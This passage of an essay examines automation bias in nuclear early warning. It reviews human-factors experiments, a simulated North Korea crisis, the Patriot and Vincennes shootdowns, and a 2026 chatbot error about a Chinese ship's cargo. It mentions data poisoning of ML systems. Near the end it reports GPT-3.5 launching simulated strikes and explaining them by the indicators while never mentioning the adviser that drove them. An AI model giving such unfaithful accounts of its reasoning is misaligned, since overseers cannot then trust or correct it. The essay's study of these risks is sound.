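All the calculations so far assume that false alarms happen at random, but an opponent who can cause one can choose when it happens. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that attackers can corrupt a machine-learning system's training data so that it learns the wrong thing, and that nobody then knew a complete defence against false inputs designed to fool a trained system. A weakness of this kind would not show up in the system's record until somebody used it, so twenty years without a false alarm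 might mean only that no one had yet had a reason to cause one.

An attacker who wanted a war between two other countries would act during a crisis, when officers are most ready to believe an alarm. Barrett and colleagues assumed in their model that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, but acknowledged that this might be wrong. An enemy planning a real strike might instead cause a series of false alarms beforehand, so that officers would ignore the true one, as in the first row of the table.

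## Whether people check less as machines become more reliable

The break-even condition depends on how much more readily people accept alarms from a more reliable machine. Nobody has measured this for missile warning, but researchers have studied it with simpler machines for more than thirty years. In a typical experiment, a volunteer steers a simulated aircraft or runs a simulated chemical plant while an automated aid monitors for faults, and the researchers vary how often the aid is wrong.

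Volunteers in experiments usually check less when the aid is more reliable. This supports the critics of trusted warning systems, but the critics worry about false alarms, and many of the best-known experiments tested what people do when a machine misses something. Less checking also doesn't always lead to more mistakes, because a more reliable machine leaves fewer mistakes to catch.

### Obeying alarms and relying on silence

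People depend on a warning machine in two ways. They comply when they treat its alarm as real, like a householder who runs into the street whenever the smoke detector sounds. They rely on it when they take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, like a householder who goes to bed without checking the stove because the detector is quiet. A false alarm does harm when people comply, and a missed attack does harm when people rely on silence.

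People learn to comply with a system's alarms when those alarms turn out to be real, and to rely on its silence when nothing was wrong. Missile crews see enough real launches to learn to comply with ordinary launch reports, but for nuclear attacks, the system has only been correctly silent or, a few times, given a false alarm.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 doctoral dissertation on how people use warning aids, describes experiments that tried to separate how people respond to alarms from how they respond to silence. In 2007 Dixon and colleagues gave some volunteers an aid that raised false alarms but never missed a fault, and others an aid that missed faults but never raised a false alarm. Each aid was right 60 per cent of the time. The misses changed only how people responded to silence, while the false alarms changed how they responded to both alarms and silence. Volunteers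 with the false-alarm aid also did worse at their other task than people with no aid.

This result supports the optimists, because a president in a crisis needs to trust an empty screen, and frequent false alarms might weaken that trust too. But other experiments have found that false alarms affect only how people respond to alarms, and missed threats affect only how much they trust an empty screen. Researchers therefore still disagree about how widely each kind of error affects trust.

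In Gérard and Manzey's 2010 experiment, volunteers running a simulated chemical plant reacted more sharply to misses than to false alarms. When the share of alarms that were real fell from 90 to 70 per cent, the volunteers' tendency to act on alarms without checking fell by roughly a quarter. Their tendency to trust silence without checking fell by as much when the share of silences that were justified dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent. Gérard and Manzey thought people were trying to avoid failing to act when they should. If warning crews behave the same way, they may go on complying with a system for some time after its alarms become less reliable.

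### Watching for a failure that seldom comes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty volunteers flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system missed some, and the volunteers had to notice those themselves.

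For some volunteers, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, the volunteers with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. When volunteers had nothing to do except watch, they noticed these malfunctions very well, and the system's reliability made no difference.

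The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, so it suggests that a predictable machine made people less watchful but does not show that a better one did. An early-warning system that has not falsely reported an attack in twenty years is very predictable. But complacency disappeared when watching was the volunteers' only job, and watching is a warning crew's main job. The crews differ from those volunteers, though, because they also have to assess thousands of harmless events each month.

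In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a system that failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than early. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. But when it was wrong about one conflict, the controllers detected that conflict better without the aid.

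*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested automation closer to the reliability of real equipment. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and had to spot a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability increased, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" their monitoring, which also got worse with experience and when the monitoring task was harder. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to describe the same research, adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were worse monitors overall.

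People who trust a system more do not always check it less. The correlation between trust, which is an attitude, and dependence, which is a behaviour, is often low, according to a presentation published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. An officer who says he trusts a warning system may still telephone a radar site to check a warning, so a survey of officers' trust would be weak evidence of what they would do in an alarm.

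In all of these experiments, people had to notice a problem that the automation had missed or failed to handle, so the experiments resemble a missed attack more than a false alarm. Even an operator who has stopped watching can hardly overlook a siren and a red screen. In a false alarm, complacency could stop him from checking a second sensor after the siren sounds, but these experiments did not test that.

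Both sides of the debate tend to overlook that crews who trust their satellites may be slower to notice when one stops detecting launches. Crews cannot see a distant launch themselves, so they could discover the fault only by comparing sensors, a kind of checking that people neglect when a machine has worked well.

### When the machine gives wrong advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015) describes an experiment with a failure closer to a false alarm. Volunteers ran a simulated process plant, and some had an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid was perfect for several trials, then without warning either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both failures reduced accuracy, but the wrong diagnosis reduced it much more.

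People who lost the aid knew they had to work out the answer themselves, and they took longer and were somewhat less accurate. People given the wrong diagnosis already had an answer and had less reason to look for another. Officers who received a false report of a missile attack would be in the same position as the people given the wrong diagnosis. The experiment shows that wrong advice is dangerous after a good record, but not how much of the danger came from the record, because it had no group for whom the aid had often been wrong.

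The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. On this account, people who follow wrong advice often do so because they have not really taken in the other evidence, which is also why complacent people miss failures. If that is right, showing a radar screen to a crew that trusts its satellites may not be enough, because the crew also has to give the radar data some weight.

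### The lumberjack claim

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails, especially the first time it fails. The title refers to a comparison with trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

The degree of automation is how much of a person's work the machine takes over. A collision-avoidance aid for pilots could display all the nearby aircraft, or only the one most likely to be a threat. At a higher degree, it could suggest that the pilot climb or turn left. At the highest, it could order a climb or carry it out. Wickens cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of studies that varied the degree of automation. As the degree rose, routine performance improved, but performance after a failure got worse. People's understanding of what was going on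 also declined, though this effect was weak. Wickens cautions that the correlation does not prove that the decline in understanding caused the poor response to failures.

Two experiments show how the effect arises. In the first, volunteers moved a simulated robot arm to a target without hitting anything. Some steered by hand, some followed an orange line that marked the right path, and some used an autopilot that followed the line for them. The volunteers practiced for hours and then completed six faultless trials. In the seventh, the researchers entered wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and disabled the warning of nearby hazards. Volunteers using the autopilot had done best in the routine trials but did worst in this one. The line alone had helped in the routine trials and did little harm when it was wrong.

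The other experiment involved 48 people with experience of air traffic control. An aid told them how to keep two aircraft apart, and after several blocks of perfect advice it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of the aircraft too close to a third. Many more participants failed to prevent a conflict than when the advice was right. Half had an extra display of the aircraft's heights, which their normal radar picture did not show. The wrong advice was equally plausible for both groups, but the aid's first mistake did much less harm to the performance of those with the extra display, who could see what was wrong with the advice.

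The lumberjack claim is about how much work a machine does, not how often it is right. A warning system can become more accurate while leaving the same judgements to its crew. Northrop Grumman's software would be an example if it only labelled doubtful tracks. An AI that combined satellites, radars and intelligence into one assessment would take over a judgement that officers now make. If the lumberjack claim is right, officers would respond worse to that AI's errors, even if it made fewer.

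Jamieson and Skraaning have disputed whether the claim applies to real work. In 2020 they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear in experiments with licensed operators in realistic simulators of nuclear power plant control rooms. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) they argued that researchers had relied on too simple an idea of automation failure. The operators in their experiments were professionally trained and worked with many instruments and established procedures, so warning officers have more in common with them than with students steering a robot arm. But few studies use professional crews, and a study of a small number of crews can miss a real effect.

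### Better AI and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications to assess, with help from AI of higher or lower quality. The recruiters with the better AI were less accurate. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply take the AI's recommendation. The recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort and learned how to work with it.

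Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when the machine was more accurate, and this outweighed the gain in accuracy. Critics of trusted warning systems predict this result, and it came from people doing their own job. But a recruiter who accepts a poor recommendation sees no immediate consequence, while an officer who accepts a false alarm may help to start a war. The recruiters' mistakes also included rejecting good candidates, so the result does not isolate false alarms.

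In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) found that wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even after a twenty-hour course on using AI. The 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases with the model's advice. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial did not test whether a longer record of good advice would have made the errors more damaging.

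The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a warning centre, the extra effort might be a telephone call to a radar site.

### How readily people comply with better alarms

Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with the help of an imperfect aid. In 12 of them he could measure how often people complied with an alarm without checking it. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were real, unchecked compliance rose by about 7 points, and checking fell by about 5 points in the three studies that measured it. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were justified, unchecked reliance on silence rose by about 9 points and checking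 fell by about 9, although only two studies measured that checking.

When fewer than about 70 per cent of alarms were real, people were more likely to check them than to comply without checking. Above that level, they were more likely to comply without checking. An earlier review of 20 studies, by Wickens and Dixon in 2007, found that people whose aid was right less than about 70 per cent of the time did worse than people with no aid, while people with a more reliable aid did better. In most laboratory tasks, then, a more reliable machine produces better results overall even though people check it less.

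With less reliable systems, people tend to ignore alarms after too many false ones, which Breznitz named the "cry wolf" effect in 1984. Manzey and colleagues studied it in 2014 in four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, where between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were real. When people had no way to check an alarm, they ignored a great many of the less reliable ones. They ignored far fewer in the next experiment, when they could check, and this held even when checking took more effort. But when their other task became more demanding, they went back to ignoring alarms.

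These results suggest that frequent false alarms don't always lead people to check. Some people checked an unreliable alarm, as critics of trusted systems hope, but others stopped responding to it, which could leave a real attack unreported. People who doubt an alarm seem to check it when the check is quick and easy and they have enough time. Bliss reached a related conclusion in 2003 from seven earlier studies, in which people who could not check an alarm were much more likely to follow every one.

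The cry-wolf effect does not always appear. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an aid that warned of nearby aircraft and was right 75 per cent of the time. The pilots did better with a version that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of false alarms and misses. False alarms may do little damage if people can dismiss them quickly, which is one reason to set a detector's threshold low.

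People can also trust a good machine too little. Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were between 60 and 96 per cent reliable and found that people used the best ones less efficiently. In a simulation where volunteers identified underwater vessels, Hutchinson and colleagues changed the aid's reliability between 55 and 95 per cent. Volunteers who started with the poor aid were slow to use it more as it improved, while those who started with the good aid cut back more sharply when it got worse. A crew might lose trust in a warning system after one bad week and take a long time to regain it, but this would limit the danger of a convincing false alarm only if the bad week came first.

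### Did the lost checking cancel the gain?

One of Schuler's experiments provides enough data to apply the break-even condition. He asked 125 students to play drone operators. In 100 ten-second trials, they kept a moving target steady with a joystick while an automated aid indicated whether there was a threat in a set of four pictures. They could accept or reject the aid's report, or switch screens and look at the pictures, which always gave the right answer. Looking took time away from the joystick task and so lost them points. After every trial they learned how they had done.

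Schuler divided the students into five groups of 25. The aid detected 80 per cent of threats in every group and gave a false alarm in 40 per cent of the trials without a threat. The groups differed only in the number of threats, which ranged from 10 to 50 in 100 trials, so a larger share of the alarms were real in groups with more threats. The last two columns of the table apply the students' behaviour in the final quarter to all 100 trials, assuming that students who looked at the pictures made no mistakes and that the others complied as readily with false alarms as with real ones.

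| Threats in 100 trials | Alarms that were real | False alarms | Alarms accepted unchecked | False alarms accepted | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 per cent | 36 | 6 per cent | 2.2 | 42 per cent |
| 20 | 33 per cent | 32 | 18 per cent | 5.8 | 35 per cent |
| 30 | 46 per cent | 28 | 29 per cent | 8.1 | 11 per cent |
| 40 | 57 per cent | 24 | 53 per cent | 12.7 | 18 per cent |
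| 50 | 67 per cent | 20 | 54 per cent | 10.8 | 10 per cent |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms fall by a factor of 1.8, but the students become nine times as likely to accept one unchecked, so they accept about five times as many false alarms.

But the aid was no better in the last group than in the first. Its alarms were more often real only because threats were more common, so the conditions in the table resemble a crisis, when the base rate rises, more than an upgrade to the aid.

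Suppose a better detector cuts false alarms from 36 to 4 in 100 trials, while threats stay at 10 and the aid still detects eight of them. Two-thirds of the alarms are now real, as in the bottom row. If the students respond as that group did, they accept 54 per cent of alarms unchecked, including about 2.2 false ones. That is the same number as before, because false alarms are nine times rarer but students are nine times more likely to accept an alarm unchecked.

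Smaller improvements would have made matters slightly worse. Cutting the false alarms to 16, 9 or 6 would give the same shares of real alarms as the middle three rows, and the students would wrongly accept about 2.9, 2.7 or 3.2 of the false alarms. Larger improvements would help, since cutting the false alarms from 4 to 2 would reduce wrong acceptances to 2 or fewer, even if the students believed every alarm. Wrong acceptances therefore rise and then fall as the detector improves, as they do in Roulston and Smith's model of weather warnings.

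Even if people accept the same number of false alarms as real, the better detector has a large advantage because they ignore fewer real alarms. With 36 false alarms, the students ignored more than a third of all alarms without looking, including real ones. With 4, they would ignore about one in fifty. A government would therefore have gained from the ninefold improvement unless it cared only about avoiding launches on false alarms.

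The estimate assumes that people respond only to the share of alarms that are real, whatever the reason for it. It also rests on only 25 students per group, and the students within each group differed widely. The students' incentives also differed from a warning officer's. They lost about 4 points on average by looking at the pictures and could gain at most 5 for a correct answer on the threat. Schuler calculated that they would have scored best by never looking, accepting every alarm if more than half were real and ignoring every alarm otherwise. By this standard the last group, which still checked 44 per cent of its alarms, was too cautious. For an officer, losing a minute to check radar data is minor compared with a needless nuclear launch, so he has much more reason than the students to go on checking.

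The students also learned from feedback after each trial, which warning officers cannot do for nuclear attacks. People seem to need this kind of experience. Schuler describes a 2016 experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which some volunteers were told that an aid was better than it was, and others that it was worse. Over two to four days of use, this made no difference to how often they followed its advice. A manual that gives the true reliability of a warning system may have just as little effect on a crew that has seen it report thousands of launches correctly. If officers carry that trust over to an alarm of nuclear attack, they will respond like the students in the bottom rows, although every such alarm so far has been false.

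## Evidence from military systems and simulated nuclear crises

The students in Schuler's experiment risked only a few points when they accepted an alarm unchecked. In an undergraduate thesis experiment with higher imaginary stakes, 113 people considered whether the United States should launch a nuclear strike on North Korea. Every participant with an AI adviser received the same bad advice at the end, and only the adviser's earlier record differed. The experiment therefore separated the effect of a good record from people's general attitudes to technology, which most evidence about trust in machines does not do.

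### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Each participant worked through five imaginary crises, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. The screen showed 25 early-warning indicators, some more alarming than others. Participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch and decided whether to launch first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could see how accurate they and their adviser had been.

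One group saw only the indicators. The other two also read risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the researcher controlled their content. One of these two groups saw sensible assessments in all four crises. The other saw one assessment that rated a calm situation as highly dangerous, in effect a false alarm.

In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. Among participants whose AI had never been wrong, 31.4 per cent launched. Among those who had seen it fail once, 9.1 per cent launched, almost the same as the 8.8 per cent who launched without any AI. These percentages are consistent with launches by 11 of 35, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34 people.

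A flawless record made people about 3.5 times as likely to act on bad advice. By the break-even condition, a better AI would still cause fewer needless strikes if it reduced the rate of such advice by a factor of more than 3.5. The groups were small, so the results are consistent with any ratio from about 1.2 to 10. If three of the eleven had decided differently, the gap between the two AI groups would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

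Trust also could not have raised acceptance more than elevenfold, because one participant in eleven launched even after seeing the AI fail. If officers accept only one false alarm in 10,000, as in the earlier example, trust could raise that rate far more.

The participants also launched readily, tending to do so once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent. By the earlier formula, this threshold implies that they treated a needless launch as only about 1.6 times as bad as an unanswered attack. The AI's estimate of 67 per cent was just above the threshold, so anyone who accepted that estimate would probably launch. A president who required 99 per cent certainty would not launch even if he believed the AI completely.

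The launch rate is therefore a poor guide to what a president would do. But participants with the flawless AI also raised their estimates of the danger well above what the indicators justified, while those who had seen their AI fail did not do so significantly. This result matters more for warning crews, whose job is to report how confident they are, not to decide whether to launch.

### How far the result carries

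The experiment had no group with a human adviser. People might have followed a human analyst just as readily after four correct assessments. If so, the cause would be the adviser's good record rather than anything special about machines. The argument about reliability would still hold, but the claim that AI makes the problem worse would be weaker.

About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Professional officers might think harder when so much is at stake, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But a real crisis would put people under far more stress, and an officer might have seen a system work for years, while the participants saw it work only four times.

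The participants also faced a different choice from a warning crew's. They decided whether to strike first, before any missile had flown, and could not telephone a radar site, wait for more data or pass their doubts to a superior, the steps that ended most of the American false alarms. They also could not put forces on alert, a milder response that an opponent might mistake for preparations to attack.

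The test was easier than a real alarm in one respect, because participants could check the AI's advice against all 25 indicators it had used. A real system might combine thousands of signals, more than any officer could review in three minutes. If people accept bad advice when the evidence against it is on the screen, they may accept it more often when they cannot see that evidence.

The failure that restored people's doubt was recent, obvious, and the same kind of error they faced in the last crisis. An officer might only vaguely remember a satellite fault from ten years ago, or know of it from a training manual. The experiment did not test whether doubt would last that long, though its result makes staged failures look promising for training.

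The researcher also ran the crises on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. In the last crisis, neither model launched without the AI adviser. With the flawless adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are of historical interest only.

### Being told that a system is reliable

A much larger experiment tested a milder version of the same idea. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds for each.

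After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI. They were told that this adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so about 23 per cent of the time.

A well-tested AI persuaded people only about 1.7 percentage points more often than one still in testing. The difference for human analysts was 1.6 points. By this measure, a reputation for reliability raised acceptance by less than a tenth, while a flawless record in the North Korea experiment more than tripled it.

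The two experiments differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but much of the gap between their results may have arisen because participants in the larger one only read that the AI was well tested and never saw it succeed or fail. Barg-Walkow and Rogers also found that such descriptions had little effect.

Some participants paid attention to the description. Those who trusted AI more than average were substantially more likely to follow the well-tested version, while the others relied more on their general opinion of AI than on what they had read about this one. Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time to follow a well-tested AI and 16 per cent to follow one still in testing. Those who had done badly in practice followed both about equally.

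Skilled people in this experiment were therefore better at telling a tested system from an untested one. That could help a warning crew be careful with new software, but it could also make experienced officers the most ready to trust a system with a good reputation.

### Who relies on AI most

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored participants on a single index of familiarity with AI, experience using it and factual knowledge about it. Participants at the bottom of the index changed their answers to follow an AI about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top.

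They attribute this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overlook its limits, and those who know a lot have learned when to question it.

The rising part of the curve supports Kania's concern that everyday use of algorithms will make young officers trust warning systems too readily. The falling part suggests a limit to this, but it rests on much less evidence than the rising part because few participants were near the top of the index. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

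Changing an answer can be right, because half of the suggestions were meant to help. A person who rarely follows the AI may be careful or merely stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn partly deal with this by looking at participants who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that affected accuracy corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. Knowledge of AI seems to have improved people's judgement of when to follow it, not just made them more suspicious.

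That is encouraging for warning crews, but the index measured things such as reading about AI in the news, using common applications and writing computer code. An officer could score highly without knowing anything about how a particular satellite mistakes sunlight for a missile, whereas Petrov's useful knowledge came from debugging his own system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

No real lives were at stake in either experiment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, professional crews accepted false reports from a real missile-defence system and killed three allied airmen.

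The Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and location, and fires missiles to destroy them. It also sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, a method called Identification Friend or Foe. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases the computer had wrongly classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

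People accepted these false alarms within a very short time. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year happened in semi-automatic mode, in which the system identifies threats but a person must order the shot. In those incidents, a crew member confirmed the engagement.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a series of human and machine failures and compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, since every safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The causes included the Patriot's software and displays, but also the Army's protocols and philosophy for operating the system, so better software alone would have fixed only some of the problems.

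Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews would have very little time to decide when a ballistic missile was coming. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in using their judgement. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators became biased toward "trusting the system without question".

They give the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War as another reason for this trust. If they are right, the shootdowns fit the critics' account, in which crews stop questioning a system that has done well and then believe its mistakes.

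But the Patriot's record was weaker than its reputation. Analysts disputed the Army's claims about how many Iraqi Scud missiles the system had destroyed in 1991. In February of that year, a software timing error caused a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown little about whether the system could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, as it failed to do in 2003.

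The Patriot case therefore resembles the third row of the table in the section on arithmetic, where a system is much less reliable than its users believe. It is good evidence that overtrust can kill people, but poor evidence that a truly reliable system is more dangerous when it fails. The crews' trust seems to have come from their doctrine, their training and the system's reputation, and to have had little to do with its true error rate.

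In the North Korea experiment, one visible failure brought back doubt. The shootdowns also fit this pattern poorly, because the second came ten days after the first. The second battery's crew may not have known the details of the earlier accident, and they may have had other reasons to fire. Still, an error that people have heard about may affect them less than one they have seen themselves.

### The Navy's more sceptical approach

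The Navy's Aegis air-defence system has much the same automatic functions as the Patriot, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy leaves more of the work to people. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so by hand even while the system is running automatically. A 1991 manual used to train them included a warning that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

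In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

The crew failed to take in a correct report from their machine, and greater trust in it might have saved the airliner. Critics of trusted systems fear the opposite mistake, in which people believe a false report. An expectation of attack can distort what people see as much as a trusted machine can, and the crew had reasons to expect one: the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

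Doubt about equipment does not always make people more cautious, either. The Navy's 1991 manual told sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no friendly reply. If there was no time for that and the right reply did not come, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. A sailor following this rule would doubt the equipment and still fire. Nuclear warning has a similar danger, because Blair wrote that NORAD was prepared to treat a sensor going blind during a crisis as a sign of attack.

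The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it does not show how that crew had trained. Two Patriot accidents and one Aegis accident also cannot show which service's approach is safer, because that would require knowing how many aircraft each system had identified correctly and how many mistakes its crews had caught.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, an error by a newer kind of machine, an AI system, nearly led American forces to board a Chinese vessel. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. At the time of the incident, the United States was fighting Iran in a war that Washington justified partly as a way to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That would have made a report that a ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear components more believable.

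An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to the Hindustan Times. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

Officials found the mistake when they examined the intelligence more closely just before the operation, according to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

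According to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the incident, and the American command for the Middle East did not immediately reply to a request for comment. In one source's opinion, the intelligence report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but nobody can know how China would have responded.

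Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the error, or what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

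The chatbot did not have a long record of reliability. The Pentagon had announced its push to spread AI through the military only in January, and one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. If the officers had known this, they would have had as much reason to doubt the chatbot as Petrov had to doubt his satellites. The incident shows that people can accept a machine's error even when the machine has no record of reliability.

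The officers may not have known that they were trusting a machine. The report arrived in the usual format, and officers would normally assume that an analyst had checked its facts. If that is what happened, their trust came from years of reports written by people, not from the AI's own record. The argument that reliable warning systems are dangerous doesn't account for this possibility, because it depends on people questioning a machine until it has built up a good record of its own.

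The same thing could happen in a warning centre. Suppose engineers added an AI program that combined satellite and radar data and showed its conclusions on the same display that crews had used for twenty years. The crews might trust the new program as much as the old one from its first day, and it could make its first serious error before anyone knew how reliable it was.

Using one program also made independent confirmation harder. The chatbot drew on public information and intercepted communications but gave the officers a single conclusion, which did not show whether each source would have supported the claim by itself.

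Someone saved the operation by examining the original intelligence, much as officers in 1979 compared their displays with the sensors, but only after aircraft had taken off. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials said the rapid spread of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and sources worried that some analysts relied on AI's answers without checking the underlying information. The officials who caught the error were dealing with a ship, which takes days to cross a sea, whereas a duty crew at NORAD would have about three minutes to check a warning.

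## Whether doubt can be kept as systems improve

American aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered that the intelligence report on the Chinese ship was false. Critics of trusted warning systems fear that crews will stop looking for such errors once their equipment has a long record of being right. Their case weakens if engineers can make warnings more accurate and still have them checked. Some remedies try to keep officers doubtful. Others build the check into equipment or procedure, so that it happens whether or not officers doubt the warning, or give leaders enough time for a false alarm to be recognized.

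### Training with staged failures

One way to keep people doubtful is to let them see the system fail. In the North Korea experiment, a single bad assessment brought launches back to about the level among participants with no AI. But those participants had seen the failure only minutes earlier, and a warning crew would need reminders for years.

Airport security software inserts a stored picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Most screeners will never see a real bomb, so the false images give them practice at finding one. People seem to miss fewer threats when threats are common, as Schuler's students did.

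But the students who saw the most threats were also much more willing to accept an alarm without checking it, so a warning centre shouldn't simply copy the method. Airport tests reward people for reporting threats, so inserting simulated attacks could make crews more willing to believe an alarm. To guard against false alarms, instructors would have to stage some, such as a satellite report that the radar data contradict, and score crews on whether they find the contradiction.

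Crews might need a great many staged false alarms to stay doubtful. In the experiments that Schuler reviewed, people tended to accept alarms without checking once more than about 70 per cent were real. A crew that tracks ten real missiles in a shift would need five staged false launches to bring the share of real alarms below that level. The laboratory threshold may not apply to missile crews, but one exercise a year would do little to offset thousands of correct reports.

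Staged alarms on live equipment can also be mistaken for real attacks, as the exercise data was in November 1979. Leveson describes a similar mix-up with weapons. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

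Labelling the test equipment does not fully solve this. Leveson uses a fictional missile-defence system as an example because the real American design is secret. Its launch station reports whether it is connected to simulators or live interceptors, and the fire-control computer warns the operator if the connection changes. But the report takes a moment to arrive, and the computer could send a test command to a live launcher in the meantime.

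Announcing a drill removes most of its danger but also much of its value. Everyone recognised the stray test data of March 1980 because NORAD had warned them about the test. A separate simulator is safer than live equipment, but officers using one expect something to go wrong, unlike on an ordinary night.

Instructors also can't stage faults they haven't thought of. Drills may still help with unforeseen faults if they teach a general habit, such as telephoning a radar site before reporting high confidence. But the training would mostly reach duty crews. Generals and presidents would hear the crew's conclusion without having had the same practice, unless they joined the exercises.

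### Showing confidence and reasons

A display could instead show officers which alarms to doubt. If a program marks one alarm as 60 per cent certain and another as 99 per cent, a crew with three minutes knows to check the less certain one first.

Showing a program's confidence helps only if the figure is accurate during the rare false alarm. That confidence is least dependable under new conditions, which are also the conditions likely to produce a convincing false alarm. The Thule radar reported the rising Moon as an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. An officer who sees such a figure and trusts the system has a reason to stop checking whether the alarm is real.

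Evidence that a system makes errors does not guarantee that people will check its output. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza. Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although there was evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. It is unclear how many of them knew that figure, and they were not deciding whether to start a nuclear war. But the case is a reason not to assume that a published error rate will make people careful.

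A program's explanation can mislead too, because it may not describe what produced the answer. GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs of the North Korea experiment after advice from the flawless adviser. In five of them, it attributed the launch to the early-warning indicators, which suggested little danger, and never mentioned the adviser. Newer models may explain themselves better, but an officer who received an explanation like that would search the data for a danger that came from another program's mistake.

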